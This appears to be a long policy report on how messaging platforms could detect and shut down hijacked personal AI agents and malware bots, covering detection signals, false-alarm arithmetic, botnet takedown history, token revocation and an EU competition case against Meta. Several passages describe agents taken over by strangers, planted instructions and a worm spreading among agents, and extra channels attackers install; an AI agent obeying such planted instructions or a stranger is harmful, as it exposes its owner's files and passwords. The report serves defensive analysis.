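| Telegram bot | Yes | Telegram's servers |
| Discord bot | Yes | Discord's servers |
| Slack app | Yes | Slack's servers |
| WhatsApp business interface | Yes | Meta's servers |
| WhatsApp personal account | Only if someone in the chat reports it | The computer that runs the agent |
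| Signal account | No | The computer that runs the agent |

### Encryption with an agent at one end

When an owner sends an instruction such as "find the invoice and email it" over WhatsApp, the phone encrypts it and the agent's computer decrypts it, because the unofficial client holds the keys of a linked device. The computer then sends the text to the model's provider, unless the model runs locally. WhatsApp can't read the instruction, but the provider can, and it can also read the invoice if the agent opens the file.

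An agent that reads its owner's chats affects people who never chose to use one. A friend who writes to the owner's WhatsApp number sees the usual notice about end-to-end encryption, but the friend's message also goes to the model's provider, and neither the friend nor WhatsApp has any way to know.

The model provider is better placed than any messaging company to notice a hijacked agent. Whichever app carries the message, the provider receives both the instructions sent to the agent and the model's tool calls, such as a request to run a shell command. If the owner runs the model on local hardware, the provider receives neither.

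### How WhatsApp found automated accounts

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes in unusual detail how a platform can find abuse without reading messages. WhatsApp checked accounts at registration, while they sent messages, and after other users complained. It has probably changed many of the details since then, but the basic method still applies.

Every account needs a phone number, and buying thousands of SIM cards is usually harder than buying one. At registration, WhatsApp compared the number, the internet address and the mobile carrier with earlier sign-ups. It checked whether similar numbers had recently been used for abuse and whether the network had a suspicious history. About 20% of bans came at this stage, before the account had sent anything.

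Once an account was active, WhatsApp measured how fast it sent messages. An account that registered five minutes ago and tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certainly abusive, so WhatsApp banned such accounts automatically. A new account that writes to dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it could belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new number. In those cases, WhatsApp relied on the account's history, including how suspicious its registration had looked. It also checked for the "typing" notice that appears while a person writes. An account that kept sending messages without ever triggering the notice was probably automated.

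Complaints were the last source of evidence. Because a group could organise false reports to get a victim banned, WhatsApp gave more weight to a report from someone who had just received a first message from an unknown number. The machine-learning system then learned from each ban, so a pattern that had once taken 50 messages to catch could later lead to a ban much sooner.

In the three months before publication, WhatsApp banned more than two million accounts a month, out of about 1.5 billion monthly users. More than 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report against them.

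The method would have trouble detecting that a personal agent has been hijacked. Suppose the owner links the agent to a ten-year-old account. The registration looks clean, friends have saved the number, and the agent sends a few messages a day, all to its owner. Its software can show the typing indicator before each reply. If a stranger takes over the agent and asks it for the owner's passwords, none of these signals changes much. WhatsApp built the system to catch bulk messaging, so it would probably notice a hijacked agent only if the attacker used it to send bulk messages.

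These signals also produce mistakes. On August 3, 2026, WhatsApp locked some people out of their accounts while it checked their "account activity and device info", according to the notice in The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026). One complained that she used only the official app and needed it for work. In Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026), the company acknowledged that it sometimes makes mistakes but did not explain what triggered the reviews.

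### What a bot token gives away

A Telegram bot has no phone number of its own, but every request it makes contains its token and comes from an internet address. An agent on a laptop might connect from three or four addresses in a week, such as those at a home, an office and a café. If an attacker puts one token into malware on 5,000 computers, Telegram receives requests with that token from thousands of unrelated home connections. Telegram can count those connections without reading any messages. Copies of the malware that poll at the same time also cause conflict errors.

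One bot token used from many IP addresses is probably the best sign of ordinary malware that Telegram can detect without reading messages, but legitimate use can look similar. A company might put one token into an alert script on hundreds of its own machines. Those addresses would mostly belong to one organisation or data centre, which should help Telegram tell the two apart. An attacker could hide this pattern by registering a bot for each victim. They could also send all the traffic through one server, but defenders could then block that server.

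The other signals are weaker:

- **Account age.** A bot that starts to send files minutes after its creation looks suspicious, but many owners try out a new agent in just this way.
- **Contacts.** A bot that talks to one person could be a personal agent or a channel for stolen data.
- **Timing.** Replies at four in the morning might come from malware, or from an agent with a nightly task.
- **Sequence of requests.** NVISO notes that malware often checks its token, deletes any webhook and discards waiting messages, which hides earlier commands from investigators. Honest software also has reason to delete a webhook, since Telegram doesn't allow polling while one is set.

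According to ConductAtlas' *Metadata Collection for Security and Spam Prevention*, Telegram's policy lets it keep records of users' IP addresses, devices, apps and username changes for up to 12 months, so it can review some evidence of past abuse.

User reports help least against the most dangerous bots. Telegram's apps have report buttons, and the company takes down bots that break its rules. But the only person who chats with a malware bot is usually the attacker, and the victim doesn't know the bot exists. The owner of a hijacked agent may not know about the bot either. For bots like these, Telegram depends on reports from investigators who have found the bot's token.

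Telegram's *Standard Bot Privacy Policy* allows the company to delete the messages sent to a bot, the whole chat or the bot itself if it decides that someone has abused the bot. Deleting messages can protect stolen data but could also destroy evidence that investigators need.

### What Telegram and Discord count

Telegram publishes a running total of the groups and channels it has blocked. It blocked 19.136 million in the first half of 2026, 18.57% more than a year earlier, according to Vedomosti's *Telegram заблокировал на 18,6% больше каналов и групп с начала 2026 года* (2026). Kommersant's *Telegram заблокировал свыше 700 тысяч групп и каналов с начала ноября* (2026) gives about 707,000 for the first nine days of November, or roughly 80,000 a day.

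Closing a malware bot wouldn't add to Telegram's total of blocked groups and channels, because a private chat with a bot is neither. When the count for the year stood at 24,778,898, Telegram attributed 391,713 of the blocks to child abuse material and 170,966 to terrorism. It published no breakdown of the remaining 98% and no figure for malware.

Discord (2026) reports more detailed figures. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it disabled 47,832,832 accounts for spam and another 1,457,752 for platform manipulation and ban evasion, which includes fake accounts and self-bots. The "Deceptive Practices" category covers malware, phishing, stolen passwords and financial scams. Discord disabled 275,858 accounts in this category and took milder action, such as a warning, on about 3.1 million. It also removed 185,388 servers in this category, about 80% of all servers it removed for reasons other than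 spam.

These figures don't separate official bots from human accounts, or malware from other fraud, so nobody outside Discord can tell from them how many bots it closed for controlling computers.

Discord appears to find a lot of spam without help from users. It received 26,174,231 spam reports in the period. Even if every report had been about a different account, about 21.7 million of the accounts it disabled for spam would have had no spam report against them.

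Discord reversed at least one action for 10.37% of the accounts that appealed, which gives a rough idea of how often it acts against accounts by mistake. This isn't an overall error rate, because guilty users may not bother to appeal and innocent ones may give up. In the category that includes malware, about 3% of appeals succeeded. Discord gives no appeal figures for spam, by far its largest category.

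### Why most alarms could be false

Malicious bots are probably rare compared with harmless ones, which makes even a good detector unreliable. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 1,000,000 bots, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious bots and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious bots | Harmless bots |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
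| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

The detector flags 10,940 bots, and only 950 of them, about 9%, are malicious. In general, if p is the share of all bots that are malicious, s the share of malicious bots that the detector catches and f the share of harmless bots that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged bots that are malicious = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Most alarms here are false because harmless bots outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Catching every malicious bot would hardly help, since it would add only 50 correct alarms.

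A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 900 malicious bots and 100 harmless ones would fail both, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A harmless script that sends server logs every few seconds might fail a test of timing and a test of file uploads for the same reason.

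The platform could also have people review the alarms. At ten minutes each, 10,940 reviews would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which a large company could afford. Reviewers could clear most of the weather bots, but they still couldn't see whether a computer's owner had agreed to the bot, which is what distinguishes an owner's agent from malware.

Automatic bans must wrongly hit far fewer than 1% of users. If WhatsApp had wrongly banned 1% of its 1.5 billion users each month in 2019, that would have been 15 million people a month, over seven times the number of accounts it actually banned.

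### Could a platform recognise an agent that controls a computer?

A platform that can read messages could search them for signs that a bot runs commands on a computer. It might check the instructions sent to the bot or the bot's replies, or ask the bot's software to identify itself.

The wording of an order is a poor guide to whether a bot controls a computer. "Find the invoice and email it" contains nothing technical, while a student who asks a tutoring bot why a delete command failed may paste in the command itself. Telegram users routinely type slash commands such as "/forecast", and NVISO describes a version of the XWorm malware whose operators use a similar form, typing a slash, the number of the infected machine and then the command.

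An attacker can also disguise the text. Lumma, a program that steals passwords, reads the meaningless-looking name of a Telegram channel and shifts each letter by a fixed number of places to get the address of its control server.

Replies are more promising, because OpenClaw's default settings produce messages with a recognisable form, such as pairing codes, approval requests and status messages. Telegram could probably find many OpenClaw users by searching for these messages. But an agent in a sandbox, or one on a rented server that holds no personal files, can send the same messages. A search for command output would also catch harmless bots that post error logs and accept no orders. If Telegram used these patterns to block agents, OpenClaw's developers could change the wording in their next update.

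The third approach is self-declaration. The agent's software could report its own abilities, since owners may give wrong or outdated answers. When OpenClaw connects to Telegram, it could report whether it can run shell commands, then update that report when the owner turns on a sandbox. WeChat's ClawBot is a partial example, because it probably shows Tencent which accounts have an agent.

Malware authors would leave the declaration out, and users could remove it from OpenClaw, which is open source. A hijacked agent would keep making a true declaration while it followed the attacker's instructions. So a declaration could help a platform warn honest owners about a security flaw in their software, but it wouldn't help find attackers.

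### What network defenders see

A company's security staff can see which program on a computer is contacting Telegram, though they can't see who is at the other end of the chat. NVISO's searches look for connections to the bot API from programs other than web browsers, especially PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool that malware often uses. NVISO advises companies to learn first what normal Telegram use looks like on their own network.

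Hive Security, a security blog, lists other signs, such as requests every 5 to 30 seconds, large uploads and programs that run from a temporary folder. It warns that alerting on a single sign causes too many false alarms and suggests alerting when two occur on the same computer within 15 minutes.

A legitimate agent can easily set off these alarms. One of the blog's searches picks out computers that make more than 50 requests to the bot API over more than ten minutes. With long polling, an idle OpenClaw agent makes a request about every 30 seconds, so it would meet that condition in less than half an hour. Security staff can then examine the computer and ask the employee whether they agreed to run the agent, which Telegram can't determine from its servers. Even if the employee did agree, the employer may want to know about an agent it hasn't approved.

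Telegram can see the bot's token, its messages and every other address that uses it, while the security team can see the program, the files it opened and the person at the keyboard. If the team finds a token in a suspicious program, it can send the token to Telegram's abuse address. Telegram could then close the bot and look for other victims. The report may also give Telegram new legal duties.

Most home users have nobody to do this work. Antivirus software might catch known malware, but it is unlikely to flag a genuine copy of OpenClaw that the owner installed.

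### The privacy objection

The platform in the example would have to scan the chats of all 1,000,000 bots to find the 1,000 malicious ones. People tell a personal agent about their health, money and work, and they send it documents that mention other people. If employees reviewed every alarm, they would read messages from 9,990 harmless bots. Governments may also pressure a company that builds a malware scanner to search for other things.

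The objection is strongest for services with end-to-end encryption. To check message content, WhatsApp would have to weaken the encryption or scan messages on users' phones before sending them. If it weakened the encryption so that its servers could read messages, hackers who broke into those servers could read them too. Scanning on the phone would avoid this, but software on people's own devices would still check what they write.

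Platforms can detect a lot of mass abuse without message content. WhatsApp banned two million accounts a month this way, and Telegram could detect a token used on thousands of computers by counting IP addresses. But a record of IP addresses can show where someone lives and when they travel, and Telegram's policy allows it to give a suspect's IP address and phone number to the authorities after a valid court order. A platform could reduce this risk by keeping only the data it needs for detection, such as the number of addresses that used a token each day.

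With or without message content, a platform will find it hard to detect a stranger who has taken over a single agent, because the stranger's traffic looks so much like the owner's. Scanning private chats would therefore considerably reduce owners' privacy and do little to protect them from this attack. Scanning is easier to justify for ordinary malware, but Telegram can often find the bot it uses from the bot's token alone.

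## What botnet takedowns achieved

Telegram can close a malware bot once it has found it, but the malware stays on the victims' computers. Police and security companies have had the same problem for years with botnets, which are sets of compromised computers that receive commands over a C2 channel. A takedown cuts that channel, for example by closing accounts, seizing servers or redirecting domains. Researchers have measured the effects of several takedowns, and their results give a fair idea of what closing a bot would achieve.

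### Botnets on Internet Relay Chat

The closest precedent is the botnet controlled through Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a common type in the early 2000s. The malware on each computer connected to an IRC server and joined a channel whose name the attacker had written into the program. The attacker typed a command there, or put it in the channel's topic line, and every computer in the channel carried it out.

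Operators of public IRC networks could close a botnet's channel or ban the machines in it. Malware with no other channel to join then stopped receiving orders, though it stayed on the computers. Attackers responded by running their own IRC servers, often on machines they had broken into. They also gave the malware a domain name instead of a fixed address, so they could point the name at a new server if they lost the old one. Others moved to web servers, because companies could block IRC much more easily than the web.

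Some attackers gave up central servers. The Storm botnet, which appeared around 2006, used a peer-to-peer network, in which infected computers pass orders directly to each other. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, cites an estimate of 6,000 to 80,000 Storm computers online at once and describes decentralised designs as a way to make disruption too expensive for defenders.

Using Telegram makes an attacker's traffic harder to notice, but it again lets one company cut off every infected computer, as an IRC operator could.

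### Disconnecting McColo

McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers, including to people who controlled botnets. Complaints to McColo had little effect. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew their service on November 11, 2008, without a court order.

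The McColo shutdown cut six major botnets off from their controllers, and spam fell to a third of its earlier level, according to some reports. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, checked this against seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply, but how much a customer benefited depended on how they filtered it. A filter that rejected mail to nonexistent addresses had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but stopped about 50,000 a day afterward, so most of the mail it had been catching came from the botnets.

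In *McColo and SPAM*, an exchange between network operators, Kelly (2008) reported in December that spam was gradually coming back but had not reached its old level. Another operator, who received more than two million messages a day, had seen no decrease.

*Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that spam levels eventually returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosting companies. Nobody had cleaned the infected computers, so those that found their controller through a domain name could reconnect as soon as the attackers pointed the name at a new server.

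### Blocking Conficker's domains

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, was designed to survive the loss of any single domain. Each day, the infected computers calculated a list of 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. The attackers had to register only one of these names to send an update, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

In January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that administer domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to stop the Conficker botnet's operators from reaching infected computers. The group worked out in advance which domain names those computers would contact for instructions, then registered or blocked the names, relying on cooperation from registries around the world. It pointed many of them at a sinkhole, a server that defenders use to receive and record a botnet's traffic.

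The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March. The attackers used those errors to reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which generated 50,000 domain names a day and could pass updates between infected computers. In April, they used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

The attackers later abandoned Conficker, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how fast people clean their computers when nobody is fighting back. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections kept rising until around the end of 2010, because the worm could spread without orders. They then fell at a nearly constant rate:

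infections after t weeks = infections at the peak × e^(−0.009 × t)

Across the 62 countries, the median rate of decline in infections was 0.009 per week, or 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infections halves about every 77 weeks. Six years after the defenders took over the domains, nearly a million computers still had the worm.

Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that Conficker declined faster in those countries than elsewhere. One possible reason is that internet providers saw little point in cleaning up an infection that no longer received commands.

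The infection was still a warning sign, because a computer that had kept Conficker for years was probably open to other malware too. About 15% of the internet addresses in the records of another botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's. Several computers can share an address, so this figure may be too high, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

### Telling Coreflood to stop

In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut allowed the US government to send commands to computers in the Coreflood botnet, which criminals had used for bank fraud and to eavesdrop on victims' communications. The court's restraining order let the authorities seize 29 domain names and redirect their traffic to a substitute server run by the FBI. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server sent back a command that stopped the malware from running.

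The Coreflood takedown quickly reduced requests from infected computers, from about 800,000 on April 13 to under 100,000 on April 22, according to eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* (2011). The reduction in the United States was nearly 90%, according to court papers.

The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction* gives two reasons for the drop in infections. First, Coreflood had stayed ahead of antivirus software by updating itself, which it couldn't do while it wasn't running. Second, the FBI and internet providers told victims their computers were infected, and the victims then removed the malware. At one hospital network, about 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected. Because the malware had stopped, the network's staff could concentrate on repairs instead of trying to prevent further theft.

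The stop command didn't remove the malware. To remove it, the FBI first got written consent from 24 victims, mostly organisations judging by the numbers, and then sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to their computers. None of the victims reported harm, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011).

By June, the decline had levelled off and the FBI wanted to switch off its server. An FBI agent told the court that Coreflood would then start running again on the computers that still had it. But the government would keep the domains, so the attackers still couldn't use them to reach those computers.

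### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet's operators infected computers through spam and let other criminals install malware on them, including ransomware. In January 2021, authorities in the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain took control of Emotet's servers under their own national powers. Britain's National Crime Agency said about 700 servers were taken offline (WeLiveSecurity, 2021).

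Police had found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet since April 2020. They replaced Emotet's program with their own file on servers in their countries, and the infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but left any other malware in place, such as password-stealing software from another gang.

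On April 25, police also uninstalled Emotet from the infected computers. This was the most thorough clean-up of the large cases, and it kept Emotet away until November, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that researchers then saw new copies, which the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, were installing on computers they already controlled. The new network was small at first and was not yet sending spam.

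TrickBot had also been the target of a takedown, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims after it. Police had emptied one botnet, but its operators could start again through a partner whose botnet had survived.

### Gootloader and other recent cases

The latest large operation targeted Gootloader, among other malware. Gootloader's operators broke into WordPress websites and pushed them up the search results. People who clicked on those results could infect their computers with the malware, which made ransomware attacks possible. On November 12, 2026, the Dutch police announced that they had taken down 14 servers in the Netherlands and, with foreign partners, seized 218 domain names and disinfected 681 websites (Politie, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*, 2026).

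Cleaning the websites should protect future visitors, but it doesn't remove malware from earlier visitors' computers. The operation is also too recent for anyone to have measured how well Gootloader recovers.

There is already some reason for caution about StealC, a program that steals passwords. Police acted against it in June, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). It was also one of the other targets in November, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The first operation probably did not put an end to StealC, since police needed a second within five months.

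An arrest may disrupt a botnet for longer than a seizure does, because it removes someone who could rebuild the botnet. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted Kimwolf, which used infected household devices to flood websites with traffic. Canadian police arrested its alleged operator in May, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

Some botnets persist even without an operator. Mozi infects devices such as home routers, and each infected device can pass the malware to others. In late 2023, someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The update had disabled many copies, but the remaining ones could still infect devices with old, unpatched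 flaws.

### Missed domains and backup channels

Spam levels measure a takedown's effect only indirectly, since a botnet can also steal passwords or attack websites. Nadji and colleagues instead counted how often computers looked up a botnet's domain names. Using records from a large North American internet provider, they compared the domains that defenders had targeted with other domains on the same servers.

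The results of botnet takedowns varied widely. When Microsoft acted against the Kelihos spam botnet in 2011, lookups of the domains named in the court papers stopped the same day. But Kelihos also had a peer-to-peer backup channel, and new variants soon appeared. After a group of companies shut down one variant, Kelihos.B, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

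In 2012, Microsoft took control of the whole domain 3322.org, under which many malware authors had registered names, and redirected the malicious names to its own servers. Yet the domains that Nadji and colleagues linked to known malware on the same infrastructure received almost 14 times as many lookups as the redirected ones. Microsoft missed most of the traffic because much of it used names outside 3322.org.

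Defenders can also get in each other's way. Microsoft's 2012 operation against a botnet that used the Zeus malware interfered with another group's existing sinkhole. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, got some of their domains back by bribing a registrar, a company that sells domain names.

Nadji and colleagues were still fairly optimistic. They thought defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active at the time through domain names alone, provided they found all the names. Their estimate covers whether the computers would lose contact, but not what the operators would do next. *Marked for Disruption* examines how the operators of three malware operations responded to takedown attempts in 2015 and 2016. They moved some activity elsewhere and continued some of it as before.

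A chat platform avoids several of these difficulties. Telegram can close a bot without anyone else's cooperation, and no registrar can return it to its operator. Telegram also knows which account created the bot and can look for other bots made by that account. A takedown on Telegram should therefore be quicker and more complete than one that depends on domains, as long as the malware has no other way to communicate with its operator.

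### What happened when researchers reported malware

Companies differ widely in how they respond to reports. Yao and colleagues, whose tool found malware that relies on web applications, reported 129 accounts, files and posts to the companies that hosted them. The companies had removed 65 by the time the paper appeared. The table shows the results for six of the companies.

| Company | Reported | Removed | Average response time |
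|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |
| Telegram | 2 | 2 | 14 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |

GitHub and Google accounted for most of the items that stayed up. The other companies removed 53 of 60, or 88%. Telegram received only two reports, which is too few to judge it by. Discord has a good record and kept the researchers informed while it dealt with their reports. Google offered them no way to submit their evidence.

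Discovering malware faster would help victims more than responding faster to reports. On average, 253 days passed between the day an attacker created an account or file and the day someone first submitted the malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. For Discord the average was 51 days, and acting instantly on each report would have saved only two days after that.

A report can also uncover other malicious accounts. Yao and colleagues started with one post on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and found 46 more by the same user. A script in one of them pointed to a second user, and Pastebin removed another 30 posts as a result.

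Timing also affects how much a removal achieves. Yao and colleagues followed three malware families in which the first program on a victim's computer contacted only legitimate web services, but the programs it downloaded relied increasingly on the attackers' own servers. A company that closed the account the first program used could stop the later programs from arriving if it acted early, but once they had arrived, the attackers would already have another channel.

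Yao and colleagues saw attackers change accounts or services in four cases. Two malware families moved to new accounts on the same service. A third moved from GitHub to Discord within about four months, and the fourth appeared on both Dropbox and Google Drive in the same month. The attackers may have moved for reasons other than a removal, so these cases don't show how often removals cause attackers to move. Because the last two families kept the same file names when they moved, the researchers recommend that companies share what they find. Discord, for example, could have searched for the file that GitHub had hosted.

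### What revoking a bot's token does

When Telegram revokes a bot token, it refuses all later requests that use the token. The attacker can no longer use that bot to send orders to an infected computer or receive stolen files from it. If 5,000 infected computers share the token, they all lose the channel at once. The effect resembles that of seizing Coreflood's domains, except that revoking a token does not send the malware a command to stop.

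If Telegram revokes a bot's token, the agent software on the computer keeps running with the same access as before. If a hijacked OpenClaw agent is halfway through uploading a folder for an attacker, for example, the upload can continue because it doesn't pass through Telegram. The agent also keeps its other chat connections, its scheduled tasks and its account with the model provider. In Zenity's demonstration, the attacker had installed two other channels that would have kept working without the bot.

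Planted instructions also survive takedowns. A worm like ClawWorm needs no channel back to the attacker, so revoking the attacker's token would not stop it. It could persist among neglected agents much as Mozi persists among neglected routers.

Malware often keeps trying to connect after its Telegram token stops working, and each attempt would give Telegram a victim's internet address. Telegram could use its servers as a sinkhole to collect these addresses, then pass them to people able to warn the victims. The records of Conficker and Coreflood suggest that such warnings work much better when someone follows them up while the threat still looks urgent.

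In principle, Telegram could send the software a command to stop, as the FBI did with Coreflood. OpenClaw relies on Telegram to identify the sender of a message, so Telegram could make the command appear to come from the owner. This would be a bad idea without the owner's consent or a court order. The FBI knew exactly how Coreflood would respond, whereas a language model might misinterpret the command or carry out only part of it. Owners would also have reason to doubt that other messages under their name were really theirs.

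The nearest equivalent to Emotet's removal would be an update from the agent's developer that finds and deletes known malicious settings or skills. It would help only owners who install it, and it would miss any other malware the attacker had put on the computer.

### What the owner loses

The FBI could stop the Coreflood botnet without depriving anyone of a service, because nobody had a legitimate use for it. A hijacked agent still has an owner who wants to use it, and how much that owner loses when a messaging platform cuts it off depends on whose bot the attacker is using.

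If the attacker has connected the agent to their own bot, as in Zenity's demonstration, Telegram can close that bot without harming the owner. This is the easiest case, but someone must first discover the extra bot.

If an attacker steals the token for the owner's bot, the owner can get a new one from BotFather and paste it into the agent's settings. The stolen token stops working, and the owner keeps the same bot. If Telegram revoked the token first, the owner couldn't reach the agent until they had entered a new one, which could be a problem for someone who is travelling and can't get to the computer.

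The difficult case is a stranger who gives orders through the owner's own bot, perhaps after taking over an approved person's account. Closing the bot would stop the stranger but also cut off the owner, who might lose their only way to tell the agent to stop. Blocking the stolen account would be better, if Telegram can identify it.

| Action | What it stops | What stays on the computer | What the owner loses |
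|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram closes a bot the attacker added | The attacker's orders through that bot | The agent and anything the attacker installed | Nothing |
| Telegram revokes the token of the owner's bot | Everyone's orders through the bot | The agent, its running tasks and its other channels | Chat access until they install a new token |
| Telegram closes the owner's bot | Everyone's orders through the bot | The agent, its running tasks and its other channels | The bot, and chat access until they set up another |
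| WhatsApp bans an account that runs an agent | All messages through the account | The agent, its running tasks and its other channels | Their personal WhatsApp account as well |
| The owner disconnects the computer and cleans it | Orders through every channel | Little, if the cleaning is thorough | The agent until they reinstall it |

Messaging companies can't take the last action, which is the only one that deals with the computer itself. A platform that closes a bot could at least tell the owner why and explain how to check the computer. Otherwise, the owner may create a new bot and reconnect the same compromised agent.

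### Where blocked users would go

A platform could also block all agents, as WhatsApp tries to do by banning unofficial clients. The effect on the total number of agents would depend largely on how many moved to other platforms.

OpenClaw supports many chat services, including some that people can host themselves, so an owner who loses Telegram can connect Discord instead and keep the same agent, with its memory and files. OpenClaw also gained its own phone apps in June 2026. Owners can use these without a messaging company, although they may need to set up a private connection to reach the computer from outside the home.

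Suppose 60% of all agent use runs through one platform. The platform blocks agents, and 80% of the blocked use moves elsewhere. The remaining 20% stops, so total use falls by:

0.60 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.12, or 12%

The platform has removed all the agents from its service, yet 88% of the original use continues. If only half the blocked use moved elsewhere, total use would fall by 30%. If platforms with a combined share of 90% blocked agents together, and 60% of the blocked use moved, total use would fall by 36%. Joint action leaves people with fewer convenient places to go, but it also affects many more lawful owners.

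The numbers are invented, and the share of owners who would move to another channel is the hardest to guess. Botnet studies don't provide it, because they describe criminals rather than people who use an agent to find invoices. Some owners would already have a second channel connected and would barely notice the block. Others might have installed an agent mainly because it worked in an app they already had, and would give up the agent.

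Where users move matters as well as how many move. In the first example, the displaced use is 48% of the original total. If half of that went to private connections and self-hosted services, 24% of the original use would be invisible to every large messaging company. Those companies could no longer warn these owners about a security flaw or close a malicious bot for them. Some owners would be safer, since strangers can't write to a private connection as they can to a Telegram bot. Others might set up the connection badly and expose the computer to the internet.

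### Whether attackers move more readily

Attackers probably move to new channels more readily than ordinary owners do. They often earn money from their malware, they have the technical skill, and many prepare a backup in advance. The operators of Kelihos.B had a replacement within a day, and SLUB's operators moved to their own server after Slack closed the group's workspaces.

However, attackers can't move already infected computers to a new channel if the malware can use only the old one. Conficker's operators were able to install their new version in March 2009 only because defenders made errors. After McColo was disconnected, by contrast, botnets that used domain names recovered because their operators could still redirect them. Malware with a single Telegram token written into it is closer to the Conficker case.

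A general ban on agents would be a poor way to reduce abuse, because attackers are more willing than lawful owners to move to another platform. Suppose there are 990 lawful owners and 10 attackers, and again 60% of each group use the platform that imposes the ban. If 80% of the blocked owners move and 95% of the blocked attackers do, about 119 lawful owners (12%) stop using their agents, while the expected number of attackers falls by 0.3 (3%). Attackers then make up a slightly larger share of the remaining users.

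Closing bots that investigators have linked to malware cuts the attacker off from current victims and affects almost no lawful owners. Telegram could also make it more expensive for the attacker to start again by closing the account that created the bot, since a new account needs another phone number.

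## When shutting out AI assistants breaks competition law

A general ban on agents can also be illegal if the platform is powerful enough. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant market position, for example by shutting out rivals. When Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from part of WhatsApp but kept its own, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to let them back in.

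The case is about assistants such as ChatGPT that run on a provider's servers. It doesn't directly cover an agent on someone's own laptop, but it is the best available guide to how far a dominant platform can go in excluding AI software.

### The ban, the fee and the order

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026). The assistant Luzia arrived on WhatsApp in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for these assistants' replies to users' questions.

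On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. It covered companies whose main service was AI, so a shop could still use a chatbot to answer customers, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* explains. Meta AI, the company's own assistant, stayed on WhatsApp.

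Italy's competition authority was the first to order Meta to suspend the new terms. AGCM (2025) required the suspension immediately on December 24, because waiting for the end of its investigation might cause irreparable harm to competition. Italy has 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Brazil's competition authority also ordered a suspension in January. The Commission had opened its own case on December 4 but didn't send Meta formal objections until February 9, so Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* ranks the Commission third.

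On March 4, Meta readmitted the assistants but charged their providers between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. The European Commission replied in April that the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. It also extended its case to Italy, which it had previously left to the Italian authority, and held a hearing on May 5, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Meta then offered a month of free access from May 13 while the two sides discussed a settlement.

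They didn't reach one in time. On June 9, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October 15, including free access. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

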